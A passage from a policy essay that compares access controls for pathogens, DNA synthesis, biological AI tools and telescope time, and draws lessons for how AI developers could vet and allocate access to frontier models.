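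Institutions reported nine losses and no thefts in 2024. One of the missing samples was later found, and the other eight cases resulted from poor record-keeping. There were also 273 releases, none of which made anyone ill. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of them, and their staff made up 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. Many of these laboratories unexpectedly find a dangerous microbe while testing specimens from patients. Vetting does little to prevent releases there, because these laboratories never asked to hold the microbe.

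The longer record is similar. Morse cites a review of 727 incident reports from 2004 to 2010 that found no thefts and, in 3,412 transfers, one confirmed loss, which happened during shipping. This is reassuring about registered laboratories, but the evidence is limited because thieves are rare and the system relies heavily on institutions to report their own failures. Inspections can also miss serious failures. For years, a registered Army laboratory in Utah sent other laboratories live anthrax that its staff believed was dead, until a recipient discovered the mistake in 2015.

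Wells, Grisham and Parker (2025), in *Trimming tiers*, point out that the government has no way to evaluate whether the rules reduce the risk of an attack. Comparing countries might help. Germany passed no new security law after the 2001 attacks and kept relying on its safe-handling rules, while *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* places France, Canada and Singapore among the strictest regulators. But biological attacks are so rare that even a careful comparison might find no difference.

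### The burden on research

Evidence of the rules' drawbacks is easier to find than evidence of their benefits. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, more than 20% of researchers who worked with listed agents said the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4% nevertheless agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the system.

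Dias and colleagues compared the number of research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. Their comparison included a bacterium that the rules do not cover. Morse also describes this study.

| Subject of the research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| Unregulated bacterium | 26 | 17 |

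Output per dollar fell by about a third for the unregulated bacterium, by 57% for Ebola and by 82% for anthrax. The rules probably explain only part of the difference. Funding for anthrax and Ebola research grew quickly after 2001, and Morse notes that the figures do not account for changes in the kind of research or the rising price of animal studies. The total number of papers rose, and new scientists entered the field, although many did not stay.

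At the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and about 13,000 people had approval. Since then, the number of facilities has fallen by over 40% and the number of people by a third. Part of the decline may be due to a shorter list of agents. New applicants can also wait a long time. One of the seven facilities approved in 2024 had applied in 2019.

The 2010 executive order that created Tier 1, as published by CustomsMobile, acknowledged concern that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research. But the order made it easier to tighten controls than to relax them. Wells and colleagues found no published criteria for taking an agent out of Tier 1, and both changes to the category since it began were additions. They describe a loop in which strict rules discourage the studies that might show an agent has become less dangerous, for example because a good treatment now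 exists.

An AI company could fall into the same loop. If it restricts a capability and few outsiders can study it, nobody will produce the evidence for relaxing the restriction. It would help to set a review date and state the conditions for moving a capability to a lower tier.

### Smallpox in two places

Smallpox has the narrowest access rule in biology. After WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or gave them up. Since the mid-1980s, only two repositories have had permission to keep the live virus. One is at CDC in Atlanta and the other is now at Vector, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia.

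A WHO committee reviews proposals for research with the smallpox virus and considers whether the work is essential to public health. WHO also sends teams to inspect the two repositories that hold the virus, usually every two years. Scientists elsewhere cannot order a sample and have to work with one of the repositories, so access depends heavily on the cooperation of two governments. WHO's members have repeatedly put off a decision on whether to destroy the remaining stocks.

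In July 2014 a government scientist clearing a storeroom on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus that appeared to date from the 1950s. Tests showed that two still contained live virus. Nobody had registered the room for smallpox and no inspector had looked there. CDC later destroyed the vials with WHO observers present.

The arrangement had kept the known stocks in two places for three decades, and there is no sign that anyone misused the forgotten vials. But WHO could inspect only what laboratories had declared, and even the American government did not know what was in its own freezers. An AI developer that limits a model's weights to two secure sites would have the same difficulty making sure that no engineer had left a copy on an old server. Such a copy would take up no shelf space, so nobody would find it while clearing a storeroom.

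### The H5N1 papers

The select agent rules control samples rather than research findings. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes how, before September 2001, proposals for preventing misuse focused on physically controlling pathogens. The idea that research itself might be "of concern" came later.

In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* about how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. The work could help health agencies recognise a dangerous change in the virus, but it might also help somebody cause one. In December, the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government would give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

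No system existed for sharing the details only with people who qualified to see them. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified in every country with an interest in bird flu, and then make sure recipients kept the details secret. Freedom-of-information law might have forced the US government to release documents it held. Export controls, which exempt openly published research, might have applied to a restricted paper. Withholding results from countries that had just agreed to share their viruses under the influenza framework would also have been hard to defend.

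In February 2012 participants at a WHO meeting, mostly influenza specialists, concluded that full publication after a delay would be better than partial publication. In March the American advisers reviewed revised manuscripts and changed their recommendation, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to apply for an export licence, which it granted. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

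The advisers reversed their position partly because the system did not exist and partly because they thought the revised papers explained the risks and benefits better. Without the system, they could not use the compromise they had originally wanted, so they had to choose between publishing everything and suppressing work that health agencies could use. By then both papers were finished and researchers across the field were following the decision.

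*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes a more recent case that went better, a study in *Science* that tested whether AI could disguise dangerous DNA orders. Microsoft worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science to offer the sensitive data and tools in tiers. This allowed the journal to publish the study while someone else handled requests for the data and tools.

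Even a small vetting system takes time to build. One organisation that Carter and Butchello interviewed was planning to check each user's identity, affiliation and reason for access, and expected to spend staff time on every applicant and money on lawyers. A foundation that shares biological data had not needed formal checks because it mostly dealt with people it already knew. In an emergency, a steward without a vetting process is likely to turn to people it already knows too. Anthropic had no formal selection programme when it chose the first members of Glasswing.

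An AI developer therefore needs its application forms, reviewers, contracts and appeals in place before it finishes training a model that calls for them.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies make DNA to order, so a person who wants a dangerous sequence may not need a sample from anyone. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the select agent rules cover synthetic viral DNA only if it amounts to a whole genome, so other sequences of concern fall outside them. The main defence is screening, in which the company compares each order with sequences known to be dangerous and checks who is buying.

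Companies that sell synthetic DNA checked customers and orders voluntarily for years. On 5 November 2026 the US government made these checks a condition of federal research funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) summarises a report in *Science* on the new policy. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days.

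Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He also warned that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which must make the policy work, has much to do in little time and no assurance of enough money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder but that some key terms were vague. He also worried that someone could split purchases among suppliers so that none of them would see the whole pattern. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers only new machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old ones.

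The US policy on DNA screening does not cover buyers without federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress should extend coverage to these buyers, and that the legal text for doing so already exists. Suppliers may decide to screen all their customers anyway, since running two systems is awkward. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects a similar effect abroad, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet American requirements. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

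*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate customers can still buy DNA cheaply and easily. If a fifth of suppliers do not screen, a malicious buyer needs to find only one of them, so the funder also wants policies and disclosures that keep buyers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

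Frontier AI has the same weakness. A user whom one company rejects can try another, or spread a suspicious project across several, and each company sees only its own part. Companies could warn each other about users they have banned for serious misuse, but an honest user banned by mistake would then lose access everywhere, so the companies would also need a shared appeals process.

### NTI's tiers for biological AI tools

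Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for NTI with funding from Sentinel Bio. It covers specialised AI tools trained on biological data, such as programs that predict how proteins behave. Most are harmless, but a few could help somebody to make a pathogen more dangerous. The framework sorts tools into four levels of risk and sets a lower bar for people who use a tool through a hosted interface than for people who download it:

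| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through a hosted interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to need the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to need the tool |

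A developer confirms that a user is identifiable and legitimate by checking an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. If the user must also have a reason for access, the developer might hold a video call or inspect an official identity document, and look for publications or other links to the scientific community. To check a specific project, it might examine a grant document or contact a second person at the institution. For their riskiest orders, DNA companies often also ask for a signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

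The lower bar for hosted use is sensible because the host keeps control of the tool. Downloads at the higher levels are the weak point, because a single recipient who ignored the licence's ban on sharing could make the tool public permanently. The vetting would therefore have to be right about every recipient. For the riskiest tools, Carter and Butchello also mention letting approved users work with the weights on protected computers that prevent copying, which seems a better default than downloads.

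Carter and Butchello's framework gives fair access equal standing with security. They note that common signs of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer and poorer ones, particularly in the global South. They ask platforms to publish their criteria, apply them consistently and accept a reasonable explanation from people who lack the usual credentials. One interviewee wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to judge the evidence, and another participant wanted free or cheap access for all legitimate users.

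Small academic developers may struggle to maintain even a simple registration system when staff leave, so the framework calls on funders to pay for shared platforms. Foreign scientists might not trust a shared platform if the US government ran it, and one interviewee said that some researchers might be afraid to identify themselves in case their interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

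The framework came from interviews and a workshop, and nobody has yet measured how many legitimate users it would turn away or how many dangerous ones it would catch.

### Vouching for an AI user

In the select agent programme an individual cannot apply alone. An institution must put the person forward, supervise them and answer for what happens, and inspectors can see the place where they will work. AI companies rely more on identity checks and on what applicants tell them about their work, although the upper tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic also involve institutions. The checks differ in what they establish:

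| Check | What it establishes | Who could still get through | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who will answer for misuse | A real person with bad intentions | People without accepted documents |
| Official records | The absence of certain past offences | Anyone with a clean record | Some people who pose no danger |
| Stated purpose | Little, unless somebody else confirms it | Anyone with a plausible story | People who cannot discuss confidential work |
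| Institutional sponsor | That an organisation accepts responsibility | A malicious insider | Independent researchers |
| Inspected premises | That rooms and stocks match the registration | Someone who hides misuse between visits | Institutions that cannot afford secure facilities |

A stated purpose is the easiest thing to fake. Harris also claimed to be researching a book. But a stated purpose becomes more useful after access begins, because a company that hosts a model can compare users' requests with the project they described. A biosafety inspector, by contrast, visits less than once a year on average and has to reconstruct what happened from records.

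Sponsorship works because an institution whose scientist misuses a pathogen could lose its registration, which would stop the work of everyone else there. Colleagues also notice things that documents don't show. An AI company could reproduce much of this by requiring a named official at each organisation, checking that the official works there, and suspending the whole organisation if it ignored warnings. The threat of suspension would be weaker where an organisation could switch to another company's model.

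Inspection transfers less well to AI. A pathogen stays in a particular room, but an approved AI user can log in from anywhere, so visiting an office reveals little about how its staff use a hosted model. There would also be far more users to inspect. The select agent programme made 196 inspections of 230 institutions in a year, while Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of users will want advanced security tools. At the same rate, 200,000 organisations would require about 170,000 inspections a year. Inspectors would be more useful at the few places that hold a frontier model's weights or run it without safeguards, where physical security and access records matter a great deal.

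### People without a sponsor

Excluding people who work alone makes sense for pathogens, because handling plague safely takes a proper laboratory and trained colleagues, which hardly any individual has. Looking for flaws in software takes only a computer, and some of the best people at it work independently. Accountability is therefore the only justification for Anthropic's rule that individuals cannot apply for its exploit-writing tier, and there may be other ways to hold them accountable.

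Poorer institutions face a less obvious barrier, because sponsorship takes staff. Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, surveyed US biosafety professionals and found that institutions with larger biosafety teams were more likely to do research with a potential for misuse. It is unclear which causes which, since an institution that takes on risky work has to hire people to oversee it. Either way, a small college with one safety officer would struggle to meet the same demands, as would a small hospital that had to appoint someone to supervise its use of a frontier model.

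One remedy is to let other organisations act as sponsors. Carter and Butchello suggest platforms built around a common funder or a shared research goal, where membership already provides some information about a user. For AI, an open-source software foundation could vouch for volunteer maintainers, and a regional university network could do the same for small colleges. A sponsor would need to know the people it put forward and should lose its privileges if it approved them carelessly. Such networks might favour their friends, so applicants should have another route, perhaps a slower review by the steward's own staff, with less use allowed at first.

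Rejected applicants also need to know why they were refused. The law sets out the grounds for refusal under the select agent programme, and a person who thinks the FBI has made a mistake can appeal. None of the four appeals in 2024 succeeded, but that may only mean the records were accurate. OpenAI's support staff, by contrast, cannot explain or overturn a decision about a user's identity. A company has reason to keep its misuse filters secret, just as DNA suppliers benefit from some uncertainty about their screening. But it can publish what it accepts as evidence that a user is legitimate without revealing how the filters work.

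## Sharing out telescope time by peer review

Astronomers ask for many more hours of telescope time than are available. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore, which allocates time on Hubble and the James Webb Space Telescope (Webb), has to choose among thousands of requests, many of them good. Stewards of telescopes have little need for the kind of vetting that pathogens require, because hardly anyone could do harm with an hour on a telescope.

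### From proposal to public archive

Suppose an astronomer wants 60 hours on Webb to study the atmospheres of several distant planets. STScI's latest annual call closed on 30 September 2026. Under STScI's *JWST Key Policies*, people of any nationality or affiliation may apply without their institution's endorsement.

US law bars NASA from bilateral work with China, which restricts who can receive funding. Cowing (2026), in *JWST Cycle 6 Call for Proposals Policy Update [China]*, reports that teams with researchers only in China, or only in China and the United States, can win observing time but not funding. STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) reports that astronomers in China led 56 proposals in the previous round, of which STScI approved nine.

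The astronomer must write her proposal without revealing who is on her team or describing the team's record. STScI disqualified 75 proposals in the previous round, 22 of them at least partly for breaking this rule.

A request for 60 hours on the Webb telescope goes to a panel of astronomers from its time allocation committee. According to STScI's *JWST How Your Proposal is Evaluated*, five experts grade it on three equally weighted criteria: its importance within its own specialty, its importance to other fields, and whether it is feasible and needs Webb. In February the panel meets online to discuss and then rank the proposals with the best preliminary grades.

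Each panel has a pool of hours proportional to the hours requested in the proposals it receives. It recommends proposals in rank order until the pool runs out. Reviewers must accept or reject each proposal as it stands, so applicants have no reason to request extra hours in case some are cut.

The panel looks at the teams behind the highest-ranked proposals only after it has finished ranking. Under an earlier round's rules, set out in STScI's *Discussion Panel Meetings*, panellists could recommend removing a proposal if its team clearly lacked the necessary expertise. The next proposal on the list did not move up as a result, so a panellist could not help a favourite at this stage by having a rival removed.

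STScI's director makes the final decision in March, and observations begin in July. Normally the astronomer has 12 months of exclusive access to her data, starting when each set enters the archive. After that anyone can download them. The exclusive period gives her time to publish before competitors who did none of the preparation, and the limit prevents her from keeping the data to herself indefinitely. The largest programmes normally have no exclusive period. In the previous round, data from 28% of the approved hours were to be made public immediately.

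### Requests that cannot wait

A comet or an exploding star may fade before the review committee next meets, so the director keeps some discretionary time. STScI's *JWST Opportunities and Policies* lists the call for proposals to use this time as always open.

Astronomers can also win approval to observe an event that has not happened yet. They submitted 94 such proposals in the previous round, and STScI approved seven. One covers an object striking Jupiter or Saturn, and another an asteroid that threatens Earth. Both approvals carry over to later rounds if nothing happens. Advance approval keeps the decision with peer reviewers but works only for events that somebody has foreseen, so astronomers have to rely on the director's judgement for any others.

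### Record demand

For the round it decided in March 2026, STScI received 2,930 proposals, a record for any major observatory. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz (2026), in *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*, report that the 2,855 proposals that met the rules requested 99,782 hours, about 12.5 for every hour available. STScI approved 254 of them, or 8.9%. It is offering up to 7,700 hours in the current round, down from 8,000.

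Access was still fairly broad. Applicants came from 57 countries and the successful teams from 37. Of the people who led approved proposals, 46% had never led one on Webb before.

### Time and data for paying members

NASA built Webb with the European and Canadian space agencies. The agencies agreed that scientists in the European agency's member states would get at least 15% of the observing time, and Canadian scientists at least 5%, on average over the telescope's life. STScI meets these minimums through ordinary selection, without setting hours aside. In the last completed round, European-led proposals won 26.5% of the hours and Canadian-led ones 5.6%, so Canada has little margin above its minimum.

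Other observatories divide time more strictly by region. ALMA, a large array of radio antennas in Chile, assigns 33.75% of its observing time each to Europe and North America, 22.5% to East Asia and 10% to Chile, its host. So a proposal from a region with many applicants can lose to a weaker one from a region with few. The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs several telescopes in Chile, accepts proposals from around the world but gives preference to its member states.

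The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, also in Chile, surveys the whole visible sky on a common plan, so its members share data rather than observing time. Scientists in the United States and Chile have immediate rights to the data, as do named groups elsewhere that contribute equipment, software or labour. Everyone else waits two years, but alerts about objects that have moved or changed brightness are public within minutes because astronomers must follow them up quickly.

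Reserved shares give governments a reason to pay for a telescope. They matter most to countries with few astronomers, which may gain little from a right to compete. Webb can open its time to all applicants partly because scientists from its funding members do well without reserved shares.

### Hiding the applicants' names

Hubble's reviewers used to see who was applying. Reid (2014), in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, found that men had a higher success rate than women in all 11 rounds he examined. The gap in any single round could have been due to chance, but its consistency across rounds suggested it was not. The gap did not depend on how many women sat on the panels.

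STScI removed applicants' names in stages. It first took the team leader's name off the front page, then reduced first names to initials, and then listed the team alphabetically so that reviewers could not easily tell who led it. In 2018 it removed all names and told applicants to write without revealing who they were.

Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, analysed 15,545 applications over 16 rounds. Men's advantage shrank from about five percentage points before the changes to about two afterwards. In the last round before the changes, the individual grades that male reviewers gave before meeting were slightly worse for proposals led by women than for those led by men. In the three later rounds with data, male reviewers graded the two groups equally.

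The best-known result comes from the 2018 round, the first with full anonymity. Proposals led by women succeeded 8.7% of the time and those led by men 8.0%. A year earlier, the rates were 13% for women and 24% for men, according to Scientific American's *Hubble Telescope Test Inspires Changes at NASA to Combat Gender Bias*. But women led only 138 proposals in 2018 and men 351, so that year's rates correspond to about 12 successes for women and 28 for men. One fewer success for women would have erased their lead. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) reports that men again had the higher success rate in each of the next three rounds.

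The same study reports that the success rate of early-career scientists on Hubble rose from about 5% to about 30% under anonymous review, and that the number of first-time leaders increased significantly. The 30% figure is surprisingly high for a success rate, since *Doling out Hubble time with dual anonymous evaluation* (Strolger and Natarajan, 2019) puts the usual rate for all applicants at about one in five. It may be the newcomers' share of the approved proposals instead.

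A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of anonymity from the effects of other changes. Reid had already found that success rates for men and women were closer among people with recent doctorates, so the gap might have narrowed anyway as a new generation applied. XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope whose reviewers see applicants' names, offers a rough comparison. *ESA Science Programme Missions* found that its results by gender were similar to Hubble's after Hubble began hiding names. Hiding names probably reduced bias at Hubble, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Even a small effect would justify the practice, because it takes little effort.

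### Applicants as reviewers

Reading proposals takes a lot of time. After Merrifield received 113 applications to assess for ESO, he and Saari proposed in *Telescope time without tears* (2009) that applicants review one another's proposals, so that everyone who adds to the workload shares it. An ESO committee normally considers about 900 proposals every six months. ESO tried the idea on some of them and has since used it for smaller programmes.

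ALMA has gone furthest in having applicants review each other's proposals. Its panels had grown to 158 reviewers, each of whom assessed roughly 100 proposals. Since 2021 it has required most applicants to name a team member who ranks ten other proposals without meeting the other reviewers. If that person fails to submit the reviews, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal.

An applicant has little to gain from marking down competitors. Each round has about 1,600 proposals, so lowering one barely improves the applicant's own chances, and each proposal gets ten reviews, which limits the influence of any one reviewer.

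*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared eight rounds of panel review with five rounds of distributed review, using more than 160,000 reviews. Under both systems, European and North American proposals did better than average, and the best-ranked proposals covered a similar range of science. East Asian proposals did better under distributed review than under panels, but ALMA began hiding applicants' names at the same time, so either change could be the cause.

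Reviewers disagreed widely about individual proposals under both systems, and panel discussion only partly reduced the disagreement. ALMA receives requests for more than seven times its available hours, so many applicants near the cut-off probably win or lose because of who happened to read their proposal. Peer review can separate strong proposals from weak ones but cannot reliably choose between strong ones.

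In ALMA's 2025 round, reviewers rated most written comments as high or adequate quality, but 10% as low. In an optional second stage, reviewers can read each other's comments and change their own rankings, but they changed only 6.5% of the rankings. One advisory committee has repeatedly urged ALMA to make this stage compulsory, but another body opposed the idea in March (ALMA 2026).

### Proposals written with AI

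STScI is moving in the same direction. Its *JWST New Features and Updates* warns that people who lead proposals in the current round may have to review in the next, or find a teammate who will. STScI has also moved most requests for 20 to 50 hours to reviewers who grade separately and never meet.

AI may be adding to reviewers' workload, because it makes a plausible proposal much quicker to write. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz reminded astronomers that submitting more proposals does not improve the odds of selection, and noted that the people who submitted the most in the last completed round had none accepted. Applicants may use AI if they declare it, but invented references lead to disqualification. STScI issued five warnings over AI use in that round and disqualified nobody for it.

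Five warnings are poor evidence of how many people used AI, since reviewers may not notice careful use. Demand for Webb was also rising for other reasons, including its early discoveries. But the rules are likely to increase the strain, because they let applicants use AI to write faster but forbid reviewers to upload proposals to AI tools. STScI bans such uploads because they would breach confidentiality.

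### Waste, favouritism and hoarding

Telescope rules are good at preventing waste. Specialists check that a proposed observation is technically possible, and STScI normally refuses to repeat an observation it already has. Public archives let other astronomers use the same data for questions the original team never considered.

The protection against favouritism is less complete. In the last completed Webb round, panellists submitted 28 proposals to the panels they served on, and seven succeeded. Of the 215 they submitted to other panels, 18 succeeded. If each of the 28 had the usual 9% chance, seven or more would succeed in only about one round in a hundred. Panellists may know best what their own panel finds persuasive, and one round is too little to establish bias, but STScI should keep watching the figure. The figure is at least public. STScI also publishes how many people from each country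 applied and how many succeeded, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does for its cybersecurity programme.

None of these rules can stop a dangerous user. Telescope stewards have had no reason to look for one, apart from rare problems such as images that show secret satellites. Webb's reviewers judge proposals without knowing who wrote them, and the later check of the team covers competence rather than intentions, so a malicious applicant with a good scientific idea would pass both.

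### Computing time and model access

Merit review suits AI resources where one person's use leaves less for others, such as a university's fixed number of AI chips or a fixed sum that a company donates in usage credits.

The US National AI Research Resource works on this principle. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in 2024 to give US-based researchers and teachers computing power, data and access to models. Companies contributed some of the resources. Applicants describe their project and what it needs, and reviewers decide which projects to support. Unlike Webb, the scheme excludes teams based abroad, so it does little for countries that lack their own computing power.

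Company schemes can reach further, but the company chooses who benefits, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their credits for cyber defenders. A company may reasonably want its credits to protect important software, but it also has an interest in projects that bring good publicity or paying customers. Researchers who hope for more credits may hesitate to criticise it. Much of this pressure could be removed if an independent panel chose the recipients and the company decided only how much to give and which uses were too dangerous.

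Merit review is a poor way to decide who may use a capability that a company could serve to millions. A telescope committee ranks proposals because it must refuse most of them, including good ones. A company deciding who can safely use a model needs a minimum standard, and can give access to everyone who meets it if there is enough computing capacity. Ranking those people would turn away safe users for no benefit. Anthropic caps an organisation at 75 approved users because of risk, not a shortage of computers, and a scientific panel would have no special insight into that risk.

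An annual competition would also be too slow. Webb's applicants wait nine months from the deadline to the first observations. New AI models come out so often that an award for one model could be out of date before the work began. Panels would do better to award computing time or credits that researchers can use on whichever approved model is current.

Following the order Webb uses, reviewers could rank projects without names, and separate staff could then check the people behind the successful ones. This would keep the review anonymous and still give safety staff the names they need for vetting. Exclusive periods would also work well for AI research. Researchers who receive public computing time could have a year to publish before releasing their data, with an exception for results that would help an attacker.

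### Dividing 1,000 units

Suppose a public body has 1,000 units of time on a frontier model for the coming year, and researchers request 6,000. If it gave everyone a sixth of their request, a project that needed 60 units would get 10 and probably fail. Applicants would also learn to ask for six times what they needed. The body therefore gives the best projects all the time they request, as STScI does.

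It first holds back 100 units for urgent work, such as testing a newly discovered way around the model's safeguards. It also promises at least 200 units to people who have never received time before. Reviewers rank all the projects in a single list without knowing who is new, and staff then apply the promise:

| | Units requested | Awarded by rank alone | Awarded with a minimum for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
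| Previous recipients | 4,500 | 780 | 700 |
| Newcomers | 1,500 | 120 | 200 |
| Urgent reserve | None in advance | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If staff went by rank alone, newcomers would receive 8% of what they requested and previous recipients about 17%. To reach the minimum, staff drop the previous recipients' lowest-ranked successful projects, which total 80 units, and give those units to the newcomers' best remaining projects. This raises the newcomers' rate to about 13% and lowers the previous recipients' rate to just under 16%. The loss in quality is probably small, because ALMA's reviewers often disagree about individual proposals.

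The 200 units should be a minimum, like Europe's 15% share of observing time on the Webb telescope, and not a separate pool. Newcomers made a quarter of the requests, so if their projects were as good as everyone else's, they would earn about 225 of the 900 units on merit, and a separate pool would limit them to 200.

Unused computing time is lost, like an idle hour on a telescope. The body could make 25 of the urgent units available each quarter and, a few weeks before the quarter ends, offer any that are left to the next projects on a ranked list. Webb's panels always have such a list because they rank enough proposals to fill twice the hours they can award.

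Safety staff check each successful applicant before the work starts. If they refuse a project, its units can also go to the next project in the ranking. Webb's panels could not pass hours on this way, but they both ranked and removed proposals, whereas the safety staff here take no part in the ranking and have no favourites to promote.

Reviewing the proposals would take a lot of work. If the average request were ten units, the body would receive 600 proposals. With five reviews of each, it would need 3,000 reviews to choose about 90 projects. Applicants could do the reviewing, as at ALMA, with each reviewing five other proposals. The body could also give very small amounts to anyone who passes the safety check, without scientific review, so that people can try an idea before they ask for more.

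## Giving access without handing over the raw data

Anyone can receive alerts from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory without a security check, even though its camera also photographs secret military satellites. The observatory filters its rapid releases and delays the rest of the data. Stewards of human genetic data increasingly use a secure enclave, a controlled computing environment where approved users analyse data they cannot take away. Both methods let many people use the data without handing all of it to each of them.

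### How Rubin hides satellites

Rubin compares each new image with earlier ones of the same patch of sky and issues an alert when something has moved or changed brightness. Without a filter, a passing spy satellite could trigger an alert that gave away its position almost immediately. O'Mullane, Allbery and colleagues (2023), in *Rubin Observatory Data Security Standards Implementation*, describe how the observatory planned to meet the security requirements of its US government funders:

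1. An encrypted link carries each image from Chile to SLAC, a national laboratory in California.
2. Software there finds anything new in the image and cuts out a small picture of it.
3. The software discards objects that match a satellite catalogue. It also discards streaks that move faster than 10 degrees a day against the stars, or whose speed it cannot measure.
4. The remaining pictures go out as alerts about 60 seconds after the observation.
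5. The full images stay in encrypted storage for 80 hours. The funders can ask for a longer delay for particular images.

The speed limit works because satellites usually move much faster against the stars than asteroids do. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above one spot on the Earth while the stars appear to turn overhead, so it moves about 360 degrees a day against them, 36 times the limit. Most asteroids move less than one degree a day. The software can therefore separate nearly all satellites from nearly all asteroids without knowing what any satellite is for.

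An asteroid about to hit the Earth might also exceed the limit. Under the plan, SLAC sends any such candidates to the Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for asteroid observations, without waiting the 80 hours.

The rule covers all artificial satellites in Earth orbit, including well-known commercial ones. If the filter removed only secret satellites, anyone with the full images could later compare them with the alerts and see which streaks were missing.

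### Ten hours or seven days

The delay protects satellites because their positions soon go out of date. In 2023 the observatory's director, Željko Ivezić, negotiated the length of the delay through intermediaries and never learned which agency he was dealing with. According to *When a Telescope Is a National-Security Risk* (Andersen, 2024), Ivezić asked to release the full images after 10 hours and the other side wanted about seven days. They settled on three days and eight hours.

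An earlier, more restrictive plan, described in O'Mullane's *Security of Rubin Observatory data* (2021), would have sent suspicious streaks to a separate national laboratory. The laboratory would have checked them against its own list and could have had some images held for up to 30 days. O'Mullane wrote that the reason for the security demands remained "totally unclear". The observatory did hold images for 30 days while engineers were testing the telescope, until it cut the delay to 80 hours in August 2025, according to the September 2025 revision of Bechtol and Ritz's *Information Sharing during Commissioning*.

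O'Mullane and colleagues estimated that the measures would cost $4.4 million to set up and $12.1 million to operate for ten years, together less than 2% of the telescope's roughly $1 billion price. Removing satellites from the alerts accounts for only $3.8 million. Most of the money goes on encryption, locks and security monitoring, because delaying an image's release doesn't help if somebody can steal it first.

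Access has stayed broad. Rubin Observatory's *Data access* allows anyone to analyse the alerts and publish papers using them, while the full images go only to scientists with data rights. The observatory issued 800,000 alerts on the first night it sent them, in February 2026, and expects up to 7 million a night, according to the US National Science Foundation, which co-funds it. Before the survey began, O'Mullane and colleagues consulted scientists and reported that the delay would not significantly affect most research.

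It is harder to know how well the filter protects the satellites, because the government would have good reason to keep quiet about a failure. The filter also does not apply to other countries' telescopes. When an interviewer raised this in KBIA's *This powerful space telescope could be a national secure risk* (2024), Andersen agreed, but said a foreign intelligence agency having such images is different from every astronomer having them.

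### What masking cost Pan-STARRS

Ivezić had been most worried about having to copy the earlier system used by Pan-STARRS, a sky survey in Hawaii. The US Air Force paid for most of the survey's development. Chambers, Magnier and colleagues (2016) explain in *The Pan-STARRS1 Surveys* that the Air Force required the survey to use software called Magic, which blacked out anything in an image that might be a satellite streak. Magic removed a strip wide enough to prevent anyone from working out the satellite's orbit.

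Magnier (2008) described an early run in which Magic, the streak-masking software, masked essentially the whole image. Even after a colleague had removed camera faults from a test set by hand, Magic reported 223 streaks on just four of the camera's chips. The Air Force did not yet trust the software either, so somebody had to inspect the images by eye before the astronomers could have them.

By June 2009 there were fewer false alarms, but they were still common. Pan-STARRS (2009) showed an example image with one real satellite and many false streaks, caused by reflections of bright stars and faults in the camera. To stop Magic from reacting to these faults, the team masked the affected areas in advance, including parts of the image that were often usable.

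Chambers and colleagues report that nearly all the features Magic removed came from the camera. Astronomers needed to study those features to correct them, so the masking delayed their analysis. The Air Force dropped the requirement in December 2011, 19 months after the survey formally began. The team had kept the original images and could reprocess them without the masks, but it was too late to make follow-up observations of any short-lived event that Magic had hidden.

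Filtering mistakes do much less harm at Rubin than they did at Pan-STARRS. If Rubin's filter wrongly discards an asteroid, astronomers with data rights can find it in the full image 80 hours later. At Pan-STARRS, astronomers did not know when, or whether, they would see the missing part of an image.

### Asking for human genetic data

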